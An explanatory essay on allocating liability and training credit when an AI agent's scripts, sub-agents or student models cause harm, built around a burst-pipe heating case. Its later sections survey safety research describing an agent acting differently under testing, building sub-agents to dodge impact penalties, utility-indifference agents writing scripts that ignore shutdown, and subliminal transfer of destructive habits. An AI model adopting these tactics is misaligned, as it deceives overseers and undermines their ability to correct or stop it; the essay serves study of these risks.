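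In the heating case, the first step is to separate the expected loss according to the faults it requires. The firm's fault alone accounts for 10. Adding the developer's fault accounts for another 50, and adding the controller maker's to the firm's accounts for another 20. The remaining 20 arises only when all three are present. If the parties responsible for each part divide it equally, the result is the ordinary Shapley value. But a court could also give the developer three times the weight of each of the others because its conduct was worse:

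| Part of the loss | Firm | Developer | Controller's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, firm's fault alone | 10 | – | – |
| 50, firm and developer | 12.5 | 37.5 | – |
| 20, firm and controller's maker | 10 | – | 10 |
| 20, all three | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| **Total** | **36.5** | **49.5** | **14** |

The developer now pays the most, although the causal estimates have not changed.

Under comparative fault, juries seldom calculate anything like this, and there is no obvious way to divide the damage from a burst pipe into parts. The percentages they assign reflect how careless each party was and, to some extent, how much its carelessness contributed. A causal calculation can still be a useful check, because a jury that assigns most of the fault to a company whose conduct made almost no difference should be able to explain why.

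### When one party cannot pay

Suppose the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the property firm and 20% to the controller's maker, which has gone bankrupt. The legal rule determines who bears the maker's $20,000 share.

| Rule | Developer pays | Firm pays | Tenants lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability: each party owes only its own share | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several liability: the tenants collect everything from the developer, which recovers the firm's share | $70,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
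| Reallocation: the solvent parties divide the missing share in proportion to their fault | $62,500 | $37,500 | $0 |

Joint and several liability lets a victim recover the full amount from any liable party. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two people who each throw a rock and together shatter a bottle worth $100. If one of them cannot pay, the owner can collect the whole $100 from the other. They also cite the principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another contributed to the injury. This principle conflicts with their own measure of responsibility.

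The usual objection to joint and several liability is that a party slightly at fault may have to pay for everything. Reallocation reduces this problem by spreading the loss. Several liability avoids it but leaves the shortfall with the tenants, who did nothing wrong. Several liability may also weaken incentives, because the victim is not fully compensated when a defendant is bankrupt. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that both the NESS test and the Shapley value can give wrongdoers the right incentives, essentially because the victim receives full compensation.

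Under several liability, if the jury assigned 40% of the fault to the sub-agent, which cannot pay, the tenants would lose $40,000 however wealthy the companies were. Juries should therefore divide fault only among people and companies. California's rule against blaming the AI likewise mentions only the comparative fault of people and entities. Lior goes further, proposing that people or companies that jointly control an AI agent should be jointly and severally liable for the damage it does.

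### Agents from several companies

Dividing fault is harder when the upstream agent, the sub-agent and the tools they use come from different companies. Srinivasan points out that California's rule does not specify which of these companies it bars from blaming the AI. The law on components has a similar gap because it assumes that someone chose the components in advance, whereas an AI agent may choose them while it works. She suggests that legislators adopt an explicit rule and mentions three options.

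| Option | Advantage for the tenants | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | They can collect everything from one liable company | That company may pay for a fault it could not see |
| Proportional fault | None if a company is bankrupt | The court needs a record of each handoff |
| Presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible, unless it proves otherwise | They know whom to sue | The fault may lie entirely in another company's agent |

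The presumption's advantage over the other two is that it would give the developer of the orchestrating agent, here the upstream agent, a strong reason to keep handoff records, because the developer would need them to show that someone else was at fault. The developer can also limit which other agents its agent may call. The presumption would be unfair if the property firm had connected the agents itself against the developer's advice, but the developer could rebut it.

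Legislators could combine the options by using joint and several liability to determine how much the tenants can collect, then having the companies divide the bill by fault. The presumption would determine who pays when records are missing. This would limit disputes about logs to the companies that could have kept those logs.

None of these rules helps if nobody can identify the sub-agent's developer. For such cases, Lior suggests market share liability, which courts developed for injuries caused by the drug DES. The injuries appeared years later, when patients could no longer tell which manufacturer had supplied the drug, so each manufacturer paid in proportion to its share of the market. If three developers had supplied 50%, 30% and 20% of the agents that could have sent the command, they would pay those percentages of the damages.

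Courts have been reluctant to extend this rule beyond DES, partly because it suits interchangeable products. Lior thinks different AI companies' models are similar enough. That is doubtful in the heating case, because one model might leave out a minimum temperature ten times as often as another, and the more careful developer would then pay for the other's mistakes. An investigator could test all three models on the same task and adjust each developer's share for how often its model made the error. If two models made it 1% of the time and the third made it 10% of the time, the third model's developer, with 20% of the market, would pay for about 71% of the damage.

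## Turning the finding into a training signal

If the developer in the heating case decides that its agents leave out minimum temperatures too often, it has to change the model, because dividing the bill among the companies does not make the next agent safer. It would usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to act as it did in the attempts that earned higher rewards. An attempt may contain hundreds of decisions but earn a single reward, so the developer also needs a method of credit assignment.

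A model's policy, π, gives the probability that it takes action a in situation s. For a language model, an action is a piece of text, such as a command or a script. The simplest method, REINFORCE, changes the model's parameters θ after each attempt:

θ ← θ + η × (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

R is the reward for the attempt, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and η sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action at step t more likely, so researchers call this a policy-gradient update. The update makes every action in the attempt more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below b.

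*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. Many of them try to improve on GRPO, a common variant whose baseline is the average reward across several attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent attempts a simulated heating task four times, and the pipes survive three times (reward 1) and burst once (reward 0). The average is 0.75, so every piece of text in the failed attempt receives −0.75, including sensible steps such as reading the heating bills. Over many attempts, the penalty on sensible steps roughly evens out, because they also occur in the successful attempts.

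But if all four scripts lack a minimum and the pipes burst every time, each reward equals the average, R − b is zero, and the model learns nothing. This makes a consistent mistake harder to train away than an occasional one. The developer would have to produce some attempts that include a minimum, for example by reminding the agent about frost in half of them.

### How the penalty gets lost

A penalty for burst pipes should discourage the agent from writing a script without a minimum temperature, but training may never apply the penalty to that decision. The reward covers a limited stretch of activity, called an episode. If the episode ends when the agent hands over the script, the reward can reflect the expected savings but not a burst pipe weeks later. A script without a minimum probably saves slightly more, so training would encourage the omission. The developer could extend the episode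 through a simulated winter. This takes little compute for a script, which runs without a language model, but a lot if sub-agents keep working all winter.

Discounting can shrink the penalty even if the episode is long enough. Many methods multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and the burst comes 500 steps after the script, the multiplier is about 0.0066. Damage of $100,000 then counts as about $660, less than a saving of $700 on the next step. The size of the discount depends on what the developer counts as a step. Three weeks is 504 steps if each hour is one, but perhaps only five if the simulation counts the agent's own decisions. GRPO, as described above, avoids the problem by giving all the text in an attempt the same credit, however early it came.

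Other agents' choices also add noise. The sub-agent might happen to raise the setting, or someone at the firm might notice the cold, and the omission would then go unpunished. Zhang estimates that in a task with 100 turns and one pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. An episode that ends too early is a more serious problem than noise, because more attempts reduce noise but never reveal a harm outside the episode.

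### Which text the update changes

An agent's log mixes text that the model wrote with text that its tools returned. Developers usually exclude the tools' text from the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, for example, give the model tool output as context but do not train it to produce that output. The update becomes

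θ ← θ + η × (R − b) × Σₜ mₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | earlier text)

where yₜ is the next token, a word or part of a word, and mₜ is 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if a tool returned it.

The controller's reply "setting accepted: 3°C" therefore has an m of 0. The model did not choose those words, and training it to produce them might teach it to invent controller replies. The script has an m of 1 because the agent wrote it as part of the command that saved it. If the pipes burst, the penalty makes the agent less likely to write that script again, even though the harm came from settings the script sent later. Training therefore still penalizes the agent for harm its tool causes when the tool's output is masked, unlike an objective that deliberately ignores some of the agent's causal paths.

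A sub-agent's report is also tool output for the upstream agent, even if both agents are the same model. The sub-agent's behaviour changes only if the developer also trains on the sub-agent's log.

### Comparing an action with an alternative

A difference reward gives each agent credit only for the difference its own action made:

D = R(actual events) − R(the same events with a default action in place of the agent's)

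Let the reward be minus the damage in thousands of dollars. If a script with a minimum of 12°C would have saved the pipes, D is −100 − 0 = −100. If the sub-agent would have deleted that minimum, D is −100 − (−100) = 0.

This is the but-for test expressed as an amount, and it fails in the same cases. If two sub-agents shut off the heating at the same moment, D is 0 for each, and neither learns anything. When both run on the same model, the developer can fix this by calculating D with both commands replaced at once, since a single update to the model would change both sub-agents.

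To calculate D, the developer has to know what would have happened otherwise. Zhang shows that restoring the exact state before an action, then running both the action and an alternative, gives an unbiased estimate of the difference for that alternative. A text log may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. To adapt Zhang's proof to the heating case, suppose that half the buildings are well insulated, but the log does not record which ones. The agent always chooses a low setting in those buildings and a high one in the rest, and nothing ever goes wrong. The logs would be the same whether low settings are dangerous in general, because they would have frozen the poorly insulated buildings, or high settings are, because they would have overheated the others.

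COMA, a 2018 method for small teams of agents in computer games, compares an action with the agent's own usual behaviour instead of a fixed default:

A(a) = Q(s, a, others) − Σ π(a′ | s) × Q(s, a′, others)

Q is a learned estimate of the eventual reward. The sum covers every action a′ the agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. If a sub-agent chooses 3°C a quarter of the time and 12°C otherwise, with estimated rewards of −100 and 0, the baseline is −25. Subtracting the baseline gives −75 for choosing 3°C and +25 for choosing 12°C.

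COMA needs no reruns, but it has to consider every action an agent could take, and nobody can list every script a language model might write. Newer methods compare only a few alternatives for an agent's turn or message, though they are still rarely applied to messages such as the upstream agent's brief to the sub-agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a separate survey with 84 entries, found only one method that explicitly estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages.

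### Hindsight and step-level grading

Hindsight methods ask how much the outcome reveals about the earlier action. One way to measure this is the ratio

P(action | situation, outcome) ÷ P(action | situation)

Suppose the agent leaves out the minimum in 200 of 1,000 simulated attempts. The pipes burst in 100 of those 200 attempts and in 24 of the other 800. The omission occurs in 20% of all attempts but in 81% of those with burst pipes, so its ratio is about 4. The agent opens the file of heating bills at the same rate in both groups, so that action has a ratio of 1 and deserves no special penalty. The ratio can mislead if the omission is more common in badly insulated buildings, where pipes burst more often anyway.

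In step-level grading, a person or a model scores each step without waiting for the final outcome. A grader could give the script a low score as soon as it sees there is no minimum, which avoids the delay and the noise. Graders can also learn from outcomes. Math-Shepherd, a method for mathematical reasoning, runs several continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer.

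How the scores are combined also affects which agent is favoured. Say one agent scores 0.9 for reading the bills, 0.9 for reading the controller's manual, 0.1 for its script and 0.9 for a clear report, while another takes three steps that score 0.8 each. Adding the scores favours the first agent, by 2.8 to 2.4. A method called PURE uses the lowest score from each point onwards, which favours the second agent, by 0.8 to 0.1. This seems better suited to safety because careful preparation can't offset a dangerous step, such as writing a script without a necessary limit.

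Any grader can make mistakes, and training repeats them on a large scale. Even the best methods for finding faults in logs often pick the wrong step, so a developer who trained directly on their results would discourage many harmless decisions.

### Training the upstream agent while the sub-agents stay frozen

Moonshot, the company behind Kimi Code, avoided part of the problem by training only the upstream agent, or orchestrator. The sub-agents ran on earlier, fixed versions of the model. As the Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, explain, a correct final answer does not show that every sub-agent did well, and a wrong one does not show that they all failed. Their method treats the sub-agents' outputs as observations from the environment, so the orchestrator receives all the credit. Its reward is

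r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

The performance term scores the result. The parallel term rewards starting sub-agents, because otherwise the orchestrator tended to end up doing everything itself. But rewarding parallel work alone encouraged the orchestrator to start many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly, so the finish term rewards completed subtasks. The weights on these two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training, leaving only the performance term.

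In variant B, this method would penalise the upstream agent for the burst pipes and leave the sub-agent unchanged. The upstream agent might learn to include a weather forecast in its brief, limit the settings or adjust the script. These are useful lessons, but the sub-agent would remain just as likely to choose 3°C for anyone else who gave it a vague task. The lessons also might not suit a newer version of the sub-agent, because the upstream agent would have learned to manage one fixed version.

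*E$^3$-Orch* (2026) also keeps the sub-agents frozen, but it branches at the orchestrator's decisions and compares the results of different plans. This combines freezing with the counterfactual comparisons described above.

### Results from training both

Several recent experiments trained both roles. Wu and colleagues tested four versions of a research system on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The last column counts the tool calls on the longest path through the work, since sub-agents can run in parallel.

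| Training | Correct answers | Steps on the longest path |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.50% | 403 |
| Main agent only, sub-agents frozen | 70.39% | 422 |
| Both, with the same credit for everyone | 71.00% | 323 |
| Both, with credit filtered by each report's quality | 73.49% | 244 |

In the last version, another model judges each sub-agent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful without seeing the team's final answer. If A is the team's advantage, meaning how far its reward was above or below the average, then a sub-agent's credit is based on

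- max(A, 0) for a helpful report
- A for a neutral report
- min(A, 0) for a harmful report

A sub-agent would not be penalised if it correctly warned of frost and the upstream agent ignored the warning. It would get no reward for inventing a mild forecast, even if the pipes survived by luck.

The filtered version was only about one percentage point more accurate than the system before reinforcement learning. That is about 13 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, so the difference could be chance. The 39.5% reduction in steps is more impressive. The share of harmful reports also fell, from 12.89% to 9.87%, but the same judge supplied the training labels and measured this share, so some of the improvement may come from learning to satisfy the judge.

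*JoMoHa* (2026) comes closest to variant A, because one model, the Engineer, writes the software in which another, the Solver, works. Training both models reached 97.0%, against 90.5% with the Engineer frozen, so a reward based on a program's later effects can improve the model that wrote it. Training both from the shared outcome alone, without the method's extra coordination, reached only 88.5%.

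In *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026), one model divides web tasks into parts and another carries them out. The pair succeeded on 37.2% of tasks after joint training, 35.1% without reinforcement learning, and 33.4% when only the second model learned. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) also found that training both roles beat training the main agent alone, which beat using a single agent.

In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a lead agent and its sub-agents identical credit. The agents' score for finding items of information rose from 31.2% to 40.0%. Using the trained model only as the lead agent or only as the sub-agents produced similar gains, and using it in both roles worked best. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that shared credit cannot distinguish poor instructions from poor execution. They also prevented sub-agents from starting further sub-agents, because allowing it destabilised training.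 Their results therefore provide little evidence about longer chains.

These results favour training both roles if the developer can filter the credit or otherwise coordinate the training. Freezing the sub-agents remains a reasonable choice when nobody can judge their work separately. The experiments all measured task success, so it is uncertain whether the same methods would reduce accidents.

### Penalising outcomes or foreseeable risk

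A developer can penalise an agent when harm occurs or when it takes a foreseeable risk. Penalising harm resembles strict liability, because the agent's care makes no difference, while penalising risk resembles negligence, because somebody has to judge how careful the agent was. The comparison with negligence is looser, since a careless person owes damages only if harm follows, while a risk penalty applies even when nothing goes wrong. The filter used by Wu and colleagues is closer to negligence in this respect, because it penalises a harmful report only if the team also did worse than average.

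If an action has a 1% chance of a loss of 100, its expected loss is 1. A developer who penalised each loss in full would impose the right penalty on average, but single outcomes are 0 or 100 and vary widely:

standard deviation = 100 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

The noise is ten times the size of the expected loss, so estimating that loss to within about 0.1 would take roughly 10,000 attempts. Wu and colleagues compared attempts in groups of four. At these odds, about 96% of such groups would contain no loss. If the risky action also saved a little money, training on nearly every group would encourage it.

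An evaluator who recognised the risk beforehand could subtract 1 every time, which removes this noise. But an evaluator who did not know that pipes freeze sooner in an outside wall would subtract nothing, and training might then favour plans whose dangers the evaluator overlooks. Outcome penalties can reveal such dangers because nobody has to foresee them. They still require a realistic simulation or real accidents, and a developer should not use real tenants to collect accident data.

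Testing mainly in dangerous conditions can reduce the noise while still basing the penalty on real outcomes. Suppose the 1% risk arises because 2% of nights are freezing and the pipes burst on half of them. The developer could simulate only freezing nights and multiply each loss by 0.02. The penalty would then be 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. It would still average 1, but its standard deviation would fall from about 10 to 1. This works only if the developer already suspects that frost is the problem, so it makes sense to also use risk scores and simulate some ordinary nights.

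### Why credit is not blame

An update may rightly change a decision for which nobody deserves blame, because credit in training depends on whether a different decision would improve future results, not on what the decision-maker knew and should have done, as blame does. If the property firm's specification had wrongly stated that the pipes contained antifreeze, the upstream agent could reasonably have left out a minimum temperature. The developer might still train its agents to include one, because specifications are sometimes wrong and a minimum has little downside.

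Reckless decisions can also earn positive credit under an outcome-based reward, as when an agent ignores a frost warning and saves money because the night turns out mild. A frozen sub-agent receives no update because the developer chose not to train it, so the lack of an update is not evidence that it acted well.

A court should therefore not treat a large negative update as an admission of fault. American courts already apply a similar principle to repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a defendant's later safety measures to prove negligence or a product defect. The developer's test results from before the accident would be better evidence.

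### When the intermediary is a trained model

Credit is hardest to trace when the upstream agent's output becomes training data for another model. In experiments published in 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found it mainly when both models were built from the same base model. They argue that training a student on the output of a teacher with the same starting parameters makes it more like the teacher in general, including in ways unrelated to the data.

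In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it fragile. LoRA saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standing instructions as its training, but in 12.9% when the test had none. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

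*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) then found transfer without LoRA in a small model, Pythia-160M. Transfer also occurred between models with different starting parameters, training data and designs, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every comparison student, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two larger models, Qwen and OLMo. Transfer therefore seems to require neither LoRA nor a shared base model, but a shared base model makes it much stronger.

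In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a teacher model can pass a dangerous habit to its students. They trained a teacher to prefer deleting files and accounts, then had it carry out tasks that called for no deletion. They discarded every record that mentioned deletion and trained students on the rest. In a simulated environment, 33.9% of the students' attempts ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model. For students of a similar teacher trained to prefer reversible actions, the figure was 11.2%, so most of the increase came from the first teacher's habit rather than the training format.

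The size of the effect is uncertain. In a simpler test, three students trained the same way chose a destructive action first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of cases. All the students used LoRA, so the objection raised by Nief and colleagues may apply. Explicit prohibitions against destroying things also mostly held. But inspecting the data did not reduce the transfer. An AI auditor checked the 1,200 records in the teacher's output that the keyword filter had covered, and removed only one more.

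The filter might even have helped pass on the habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's records, so which tasks remained could have carried information about the teacher. But larger models showed transfer with much less filtering, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

If the upstream agent in the heating case had written training examples for a small heating model, an investigator might find nothing wrong with any of them and still be unable to clear the agent. A better test would be to train a second model on the same tasks, with answers from an agent that reliably sets a minimum temperature. If only the first model let buildings freeze, and the result held over several training runs, the upstream agent's examples would be the likely cause. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) offers another kind of evidence by measuring how far a student's internal activity has moved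 in the direction that separates its teacher from the original model.

Penalising the student would not correct the agent that wrote the examples, because that agent's episode ended before the student's training began. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student in ambiguous situations. For the heating model, that would mean asking both to cut costs on a freezing night without mentioning the pipes.

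## Setting objectives and rules for an AI that makes other things

A developer has to decide whether an agent's objective should include the harm done by its scripts, sub-agents or student models. Including that harm lets the developer penalise the agent for it, but an agent whose objective depends on what others do has a reason to influence them, perhaps by deceiving them. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed agents that ignore part of their own influence.

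### Agents that ignore their influence on other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, by Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, starts from causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action with the best causal consequences. Under LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, the agent first removes the last causal link on every path from its current decision to another agent's decision, or to a later decision of its own. It then compares its options as if none of them could change those decisions.

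The agent still needs a prediction of what the others will do. Shimi and Hubinger have it start from a fixed estimate of its own choice and average over that. Take the probabilities used earlier for direct and indirect effects, where the sub-agent in variant B lowers the setting with probability 0.5 if the script has no minimum and 0.1 if it has one. An upstream agent that gives itself a 50% chance of including a minimum puts the sub-agent's probability at 0.3, whichever script it then writes. Its estimates of the chance of a burst are:

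Without a minimum: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

With a minimum: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.09

So the omission appears to add 0.29 to the chance of a burst, when it adds 0.47. With $100,000 at stake, the agent counts $29,000 of expected damage instead of $47,000. It also has no reason to put a frost warning in the sub-agent's brief or to leave a note for a later run of itself, because each works only by changing what the recipient decides.

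In return, the agent has no incentive to mislead anyone. Suppose an ordinary agent would save more money without a minimum, but expects the developer's testers to correct it if they notice. It might include the minimum during testing and drop it after release. An LCDT agent gains nothing by impressing the testers, since it treats their decisions as fixed. It would leave the minimum out during testing too, where the testers can see the problem and retrain the agent.

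In the comments on the post, Joe Collman objected that such an agent would accept an arbitrarily bad outcome that passes through other agents in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, not one with good aims, and that developers can correct bad behaviour they can see. The reply is fair if testing covers the situations that matter, but in variant B the damage came weeks later, on a freezing night, so testers might never have seen it.

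Collman also pointed out that an LCDT agent can change what another agent's choice leads to, for example by rewiring two buttons so that each does what the other did. This could help in variant B, because the agent would still have a reason to make the controller reject low settings. But the agent could also disconnect the switch that the firm's staff use to raise the heating. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide what it had done.

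Shimi and Hubinger accept that an LCDT agent could not ask a person to open a door. They mainly want to use such an agent to simulate a human's reasoning without altering the human. The method defeats most of the purpose of an agent whose job is to brief sub-agents. It also requires the agent to know which things are agents. If the agent classes a sub-agent as ordinary software, like the script in variant A, it does not cut the causal link from its decision to the sub-agent, and all the usual incentives return.

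### Choosing which effects to ignore

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let the designer choose which effects the agent ignores. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, as people's political beliefs may be. The agent evaluates each action *a* as if the delicate part, Z, had developed as it would have under a default action *ā*:

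objective = U(a, Z under ā)

In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still there, so that path has no value and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

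Suppose the designer treats the sub-agent's behaviour in variant B as delicate and makes a script with a minimum the default. The upstream agent then assumes that the sub-agent lowers the setting with probability 0.1 whatever happens. Leaving out the minimum appears to add 0.23 to the chance of a burst, which is Pearl's natural direct effect. If the default is a script without a minimum, the apparent increase is 0.35. With either default, sending the sub-agent a frost warning doesn't change the upstream agent's estimate of the chance of a burst.

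Farquhar and colleagues' method removes an agent's incentive to influence something, but they say this makes the agent safe only if its unplanned side effects on that thing are also harmless. They tested the method in a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

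The sub-agent in variant B fails this condition because the harm came from a vague brief, not from a plan to influence the sub-agent. The tenants' opinions are a better candidate for delicate treatment. An agent whose only objective is to cut costs could save money by persuading tenants that cold flats are healthy. A designer could remove that incentive and still make the agent count everything the sub-agent does to the pipes. LCDT doesn't allow this, since it cuts the links to both tenants and sub-agents.

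### Power handed to a sub-agent

Other safety proposals fail unless they cover what an agent makes. An impact penalty is meant to stop an agent from changing the world too much while it pursues its goal. One version, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve various other goals, which is a rough measure of its power. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong shows how an agent can get around such a penalty by building another agent.

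A robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the robot itself could reach a red button. Suppose the measure of its power is 0.9ᵈ, where *d* is its distance from the red button in steps. The robot starts 10 steps away, where the measure is about 0.35. The short route to the blue button passes one step from the red one, where the measure is 0.9. Taking that route would incur a penalty of 0.55, the difference between the two values, so the robot should take a longer route.

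Instead of taking the short route itself, the robot builds a sub-agent and sends it that way. The robot stays 10 steps from the red button, and the penalty is zero even while the sub-agent stands next to the button. Building the sub-agent doesn't have to trigger the penalty either, because the robot can program it to stand still for as long as the robot heads for the red button, so that the robot's own chances never change.

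The trick works only if the robot gives up control of the sub-agent. If the robot could order the sub-agent to press the red button, the sub-agent's position would count towards the robot's own power. Armstrong also finds that the trick works for penalties on gaining power but not for penalties on losing it. More generally, an agent can lower its measured power by restricting its own future options, and building a sub-agent is just a convenient way to do this.

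An obvious fix is to count the sub-agent's power too, but the measure would then need a way to identify sub-agents. Armstrong asks how it should treat a boulder that the robot sets rolling past the red button. We can't sensibly ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, and a sub-agent with fixed programming may be no more able to turn than the boulder. Another fix is to penalise the robot for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal, but a carefully timed sub-agent can still get around that penalty.

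One commenter asked who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, and suggested that impact measures will need some of the detail people use to answer such questions. Alex Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation, replied that responsibility is a distraction and that the right measure should be simple. Turner may be right that a measure of power need not assign blame, but it does have to specify whose power counts, and Armstrong's example shows that measuring only the agent's own power is not enough.

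Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses a form of attainable utility to measure an agent's impact, but ranks low impact below deferring to humans, preserving their access to the off switch, and being truthful. Under that ranking, an agent could not use a low impact score to justify building a sub-agent that blocked the switch.

### Shutdown that carries over to whatever an agent makes

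An AI system is "corrigible" if it cooperates when its developers try to correct it or turn it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. It should also create sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too. Without this last requirement, pressing the button in variant B might stop the upstream agent but leave the sub-agent running.

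Soares and colleagues show that one promising design makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button, but completely fails the requirement on sub-agents. The design, utility indifference, aims to make the agent equally satisfied whether or not anyone presses the button. If nobody does, the agent receives its normal utility, U_N. If somebody does, it receives a shutdown utility, U_S, plus a compensation f:

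f = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if somebody presses]

Suppose the upstream agent can write a script that stops on command, or a slightly cheaper one that ignores the command and would then do $100,000 of damage. The figures are invented:

| | Script that stops on command | Script that ignores the command |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility, if nobody presses | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Shutdown utility, if somebody presses | 0 | −100,000 |
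| Compensation | 1,000 | 101,001 |
| Total if somebody presses | 1,000 | 1,001 |

The compensation cancels the damage exactly, so the agent prefers the script that ignores the command because choosing it gains 1. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the gain and however large the damage. In their example, an agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site and won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when told. The design also leaves the agent with some incentives to cause or prevent a press of the button. For example, it might build a device that presses the button whenever the agent gets bad news.

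An agent required to pass on shutdown above all else might use enormous resources checking repeatedly that everything it had made could stop. It is also unclear what stopping should mean. Soares and colleagues point out that machinery that halts at once may endanger people nearby. In the heating case, a shutdown that left the controller set to 3°C would burst the pipes, so the sub-agent should restore a safe setting before it stops.

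Later work has approached the requirement in several ways. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that systems that learn what people want by observing them can fail every shutdown requirement, including the one on sub-agents, if their model of human preferences is wrong. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent to counteract its incentive to resist changes to its goals.

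*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an agent's goal to give it a small bonus for accepting corrections, and extends this to every agent that descends from it. The paper proves that the change does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests a correction. But the proof uses a simplified model with a known set of actions that create agents that don't accept corrections. Developers seldom have such a list. Whether the instruction "Adjust the script to reduce costs" produces a sub-agent that will stop on request depends on the sub-agent's model, its permissions and the surrounding software.

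Some recent work omits the requirement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires only that an agent shut down on request, and not prevent such requests, in specified circumstances. It also allows an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. This narrower problem is easier to solve, and specifying the circumstances makes sense for a heating system in winter, but a solution would not be enough for an agent that starts sub-agents.

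### What the developers' rules require

Developers don't rely on formal objectives alone. They also write rules in ordinary language and train their models to follow them.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to hold direct harm to a higher standard than harm that occurs through a third party's free actions, and to hold what it does on its own initiative to a higher standard than what it was asked to do. For example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who later breaks in. In variant A, the harm is fairly direct and nobody asked for a script without a minimum, so neither distinction reduces the upstream agent's responsibility.

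Anthropic wants Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, when pausing for human approval is most likely to be worth the delay. When Claude directs other agents, its role is roughly that of a business or user normally directing Claude. It should give the agents clear instructions and make sure they can verify any approvals those instructions mention. Claude should not help other AIs, including copies of itself, escape human oversight. If it helps train a model, it should follow the intentions of the people it works for and not try to pass on its own traits.

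OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) plays a similar role for the company's models. It prohibits them outright from facilitating the gravest harms, such as terrorism or the creation of biological weapons, so someone else's later choice does not excuse a model's part. Its highest-ranking rules, which no user or business can override, also cover direct physical harm to people. For other harmful requests, a model should follow instructions unless they fall into categories that call for refusal or a safer answer.

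OpenAI tells its models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file. It gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file because the assistant misunderstood the task. The missing minimum temperature is a similar mistake. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in details missing from its instructions while carefully controlling side effects. OpenAI updated the rules in August 2026, but the main changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other topics, such as conversations with teenagers.

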